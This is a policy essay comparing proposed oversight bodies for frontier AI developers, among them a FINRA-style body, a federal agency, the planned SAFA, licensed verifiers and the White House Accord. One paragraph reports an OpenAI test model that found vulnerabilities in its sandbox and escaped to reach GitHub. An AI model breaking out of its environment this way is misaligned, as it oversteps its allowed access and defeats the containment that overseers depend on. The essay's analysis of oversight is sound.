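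He says the approach would support innovation while encouraging responsible behaviour. If that only means that tests should be quick and exempt small companies, the body would still have a single goal. If a founding law listed innovation as a second duty, its staff would have to decide in only 30 days how much risk a popular product justifies.

### From voluntary to compulsory

The weakest point of Hassabis's plan is the step from the first stage to the second. He doesn't say when it should happen or who decides that the tests are good enough. A developer whose model does badly has a reason to argue that the tests aren't robust yet, and given the state of the science, it might often be right. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the non-profit LawZero, told Fortune that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but that "we absolutely need a clear and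 precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

The American electricity industry took almost 40 years to move from voluntary to binding reliability standards. Utilities set up a reliability council in 1968, after a large blackout, and its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. That blackout, rather than any finding that the standards had matured, led Congress to pass a law in 2005 to make such standards binding, and they became enforceable in 2007. The council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, can fine a utility more than $1 million a day for a violation, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

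The energy commission has the same kind of relationship with the reliability corporation as the SEC has with the private regulators it oversees. This is contrary to what Kahn writes, which is that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations and oversee them. Congress could therefore choose a supervisor for an AI body that has some knowledge of computers, or create one. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, to put an AI body under the SEC. The SEC knows a lot about supervising private regulators, but it has no particular expertise in assessing whether a model can help somebody make a virus.

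A review shortly before release also comes late. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model it had been testing internally. The model was supposed to post a result on GitHub, a website for sharing code, but it was running in an environment without access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding vulnerabilities in that environment and used them to get out. A standards body that first sees a model in the month before release can't prevent this kind of harm, because it happens while the developer is still working on the model.

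### A federal agency instead

Under Dario Amodei's alternative, which Axios likens to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a developer couldn't decline the review even at the start. Neither scheme was in place in June, when the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch to partners that the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A developer that expects government control anyway has good reason to want it to be predictable, which may explain why company heads endorsed Hassabis's plan so quickly. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman endorsed it, Sam Altman called it thoughtful, and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point.

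The agency's main practical disadvantages are that Congress would have to create it, which would take time, and that federal salary limits would apply unless Congress lifted them. FINRA pays its chief executive more than $2 million a year, while the head of the SEC, which oversees FINRA, earns less than $200,000. An AI agency would have to recruit from companies that pay even better than Wall Street.

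An agency can also come to rely on industry's judgement. The FAA has long let aircraft makers' own employees do part of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and expertise to do it all. Boeing's employees did much of that work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been far too weak. So a public budget and the power to ban a product aren't enough if the agency can't check what the company tells it. Amodei may still be right to choose an agency, but that choice doesn't guarantee effective oversight.

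### Separate money for the standards

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body on the FINRA model could work, but they think Hassabis's outline leaves out most of what would make it trustworthy. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They consider a majority of outsiders on the board only a partial remedy because of "composition drift", in which public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The board's attention then moves away from the public's priorities, even though those members still formally count as outsiders.

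That is one reason they want to keep company money out of the safety specifications. Companies would instead fund the shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluation. Their example pairs RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

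This division is sensible because a company has less influence over the verdict when it pays for a computer than when it pays for the definition of safety. Industry will still have some influence, since whoever writes the standards will depend on the developers for much of what they know about the newest models. The money for the standards also has to come from a government or a charity, either of which can lose interest. The Health Effects Institute dealt with this by having two sponsors with opposite interests.

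Developers now decide release by release whether an evaluator may see a model, and under what conditions. Nguyen and colleagues propose a better arrangement, in which multi-year agreements combine a company's payments with access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. The model that broke out to reach GitHub could then have been examined before anyone planned to sell it. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to sign.

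Unlike FINRA, which regulates brokers, the body would also hold dangerous information, such as how to attack a power grid. Its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies, and intelligence agencies might want to classify whatever it found. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Unless these levels are settled in advance, findings that merely embarrass a company could be kept secret along with the dangerous ones.

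The proposal also calls for board seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and for protected funding to assess effects on matters such as privacy. This would widen the body's scope without necessarily adding a conflicting goal. But the body's certificate is also meant to help American models sell abroad. If staff began to treat those sales as a measure of success, they would have a second goal, with progress that is easy to measure.

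### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that follows the FINRA model but without government involvement. Nearly everything known about it comes from unnamed sources cited by The Information. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has confirmed only that the companies are working together and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

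According to 李, SAFA plans to work on testing, incident reports and the accreditation of auditors, and would also spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made. This last task is easy to overlook but may be the most useful. Developers have made many promises in terms as vague as "appropriate safeguards". If SAFA turned these into requirements an auditor could check, outsiders could at least tell which companies had broken their promises.

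The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the American government's centre, already does some testing, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts in the industry about whether the centre has the expertise and money to test increasingly complex models. Some members of the group want to add more tests to the centre's programme. Given the centre's small budget, this could be a sensible way to share the work, but it could also allow a developer to pick the more favourable of two results unless SAFA and the centre agreed to publish both. The group had not settled how to divide the work or what the rules for membership would be.

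The founders were also discussing who should lead it. The names included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Some of these people had not been approached. The list suggests that the companies wanted to look acceptable to both parties, and it shows how small the field is. METR evaluates models for developers, so it might one day seek accreditation from a body that its founder advises.

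The first plan included a federal supervisor, but that role disappeared when the draft executive order stalled. Stan attributes the stall to a lack of support inside the administration. Besides losing federal oversight, SAFA has no law behind it, so it can't make Meta join or stop Google from resigning. A developer that thinks SAFA has treated it unfairly has no public authority to appeal to. If the three founders pay equal shares, one departure would cost SAFA a third of its income.

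SAFA would also have weaker protection in court. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. Competition law applied because no public agency had the power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the court rejected a case against NASD over rules on selling mutual funds, because the SEC had the power to supervise those rules. If SAFA tried to punish a company, its legal position would be closer to the exchange's than to NASD's. Its founders may therefore prefer not to give it the power to impose penalties, which would make it resemble the early Responsible Care more than FINRA.

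李 also quotes someone who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum and who doubts that a new organisation will solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create one to respond to public worry. By early December 2026 the three companies had not announced a launch, and no established news organisation had reported one. A news aggregator's claim that SAFA formally launched in October remains unconfirmed.

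### Competing private verifiers

A government could license several private verifiers and let developers choose among them, instead of relying on a single body for the whole field, such as FINRA or SAFA. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described such "regulatory markets" in 2019. In their version, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a given type of accident, and companies must buy the services of a licensed private regulator that works out how to achieve them.

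The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. A government agency licenses private bodies to certify frontier developers.
2. Each body writes its own detailed standards and tests.
3. A developer that wants to take part picks one and pays it.
4. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.
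5. The agency checks the private bodies and can take away the licence of one that does its job badly.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, used a similar idea. The state's attorney general would designate the private bodies that issue certificates, and a developer could use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Competition among verifiers has advantages. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and several verifiers can try different methods, while a single body may keep its first one for years. Verifiers can also pay market salaries. However, in practice a company only has to capture the verifier it uses, although proponents of competition argue that it would have to capture several.

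The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $5 million a year on each client and can attract three extra clients by being lenient. Leniency then earns it an extra $15 million a year. If its licence is worth $60 million in future profits, a lenient verifier's chance of losing it must be above 25% a year before strictness is more profitable. The agency would need good evidence of leniency long before any disaster, and nobody in this field has such evidence.

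In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 that, for one common pollutant, those auditors found 7% of factories over the legal limit when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and remeasured pollution from some of the same chimneys to check the auditors' readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

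An AI agency could copy this by assigning verifiers itself. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't reward a friendly verifier with more business, so verifiers would compete to convince the agency that they were accurate rather than to please developers. Checking their accuracy would be harder than in the experiment, where researchers could find out who had lied by measuring a chimney's emissions again. An agency that repeats a test of a model's hacking ability learns only whether the verifier did the test honestly, not whether the test missed a danger.

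Protection from lawsuits encourages developers to participate, but it takes away some of the public's legal recourse. It appeals most to companies that expect to be sued, and may not be worth the trouble for a start-up with few assets. It also weakens another reason for developers to be careful. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argues in WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the only way to reduce AI's harms is through robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. On that view, a lenient certificate is worse than none, because an uncertified developer can still be held liable in court.

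### The White House Accord

While these plans were under discussion, the administration chose something lighter. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company is to have four layers of control:

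- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses them separately;
- an independent committee of its board of directors that receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

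The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps should later become law. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told WBOI that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought that the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including freedom to improve safety.

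Meta's and Nvidia's signatures are the most surprising part of the Accord, since both companies oppose new AI rules and neither signed the Paris call. The Accord's first principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", helps explain why they signed. It is very close to Mark Zuckerberg's position in September, when he rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should answer for its own products. The Accord gives no outsider authority over any company, so a company that objects to common rules can sign it without changing its position.

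On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. The White House statement, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes it, gives two deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026 the companies will each form an internal team and hire an external auditor. They will also announce how they plan to put the technical controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 they will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and each "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

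*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of the passage on technical controls. The companies have to provide only "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls by the December deadline. The statement as quoted sets no date by which the controls have to work.

Oddly, an auditor hired in December will start a month before the standards it is supposed to check against are due. This may not be a serious problem, because a good auditor could help write them. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor before fixing the standard has a lot of influence over the result, and the experience in Gujarat suggests that such influence can bias audits. SAFA could help by accrediting auditors, but it may not exist by then. The four layers also don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so a critical report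 might only reach the board committee.

One advantage of the Accord over a promise to behave well is that it places duties on particular people inside the company. Directors who received a written warning about a model will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing, and shareholders or courts may hold the warning against them. This gives the Accord some indirect force, which would be greater if outsiders knew the warnings existed.

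### Whether a developer can refuse, choose its judge or leave

A developer that wants to avoid a strict verdict can refuse to take part, look for a more lenient judge, or resign after it loses. The designs differ a good deal in how far they allow this:

| Design | Who pays and who decides | Can a developer refuse? | Can it choose a lenient judge? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for brokers | Members pay; a board with a public majority decides, under the SEC | No, if it trades for the public | No, there is only one | Only by giving up that business |
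| Hassabis's body, first stage | Mostly industry pays; a mixed board decides, under federal oversight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hassabis's body, second stage | The same | Not if it wants to deploy in the United States | No | Only by giving up the American market |
| Amodei's federal agency | The government decides | No | No | Only by moving out of its reach |
| SAFA | The founders are expected to pay; the board is undecided, with no public supervisor | Yes | Possibly, if it can choose among accredited auditors | Yes, with no known penalty |
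| Ball's licensed verifiers | Developers pay; the verifier decides, under a government licence | Yes, but it gets no protection from lawsuits | Yes, unless the government assigns the verifier | Yes, but it loses the protection |
| White House Accord | Each company pays its own auditor; its own directors decide | Yes | Yes | Yes, at some political cost |

The Accord may be stronger in practice than the last row suggests. The government that froze Anthropic's models in June could do something similar to a company that left, and every signatory knows this. But this informal threat depends on what the White House wants at the time. Because it isn't tied to the Accord's terms, the government could punish a company for a political quarrel as easily as for a bad audit. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also has a regulator behind it, but that regulator's powers come from law and concern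 reactor safety.

FINRA has the firmest hold on its members, but critics' complaints show that this does little to guarantee good oversight. A company that can't leave has more reason to influence the rules from inside, and may still be able to. Compulsory membership therefore makes it more important that the board and the standards are independent. It would be a mistake to give an AI body a monopoly like FINRA's before settling the rest of its constitution.

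Even the strictest designs have two gaps. If a developer has published a model's weights, a body that finds a new danger after release can punish the developer but can't remove the model. Most of the plans also apply only when a company wants to release a model, so they don't cover a developer that uses a powerful model for its own research without selling it. Kahn points out that a government could have a model built for its armed forces and never submit it to a commercial standards body, however dangerous it was to everyone else.
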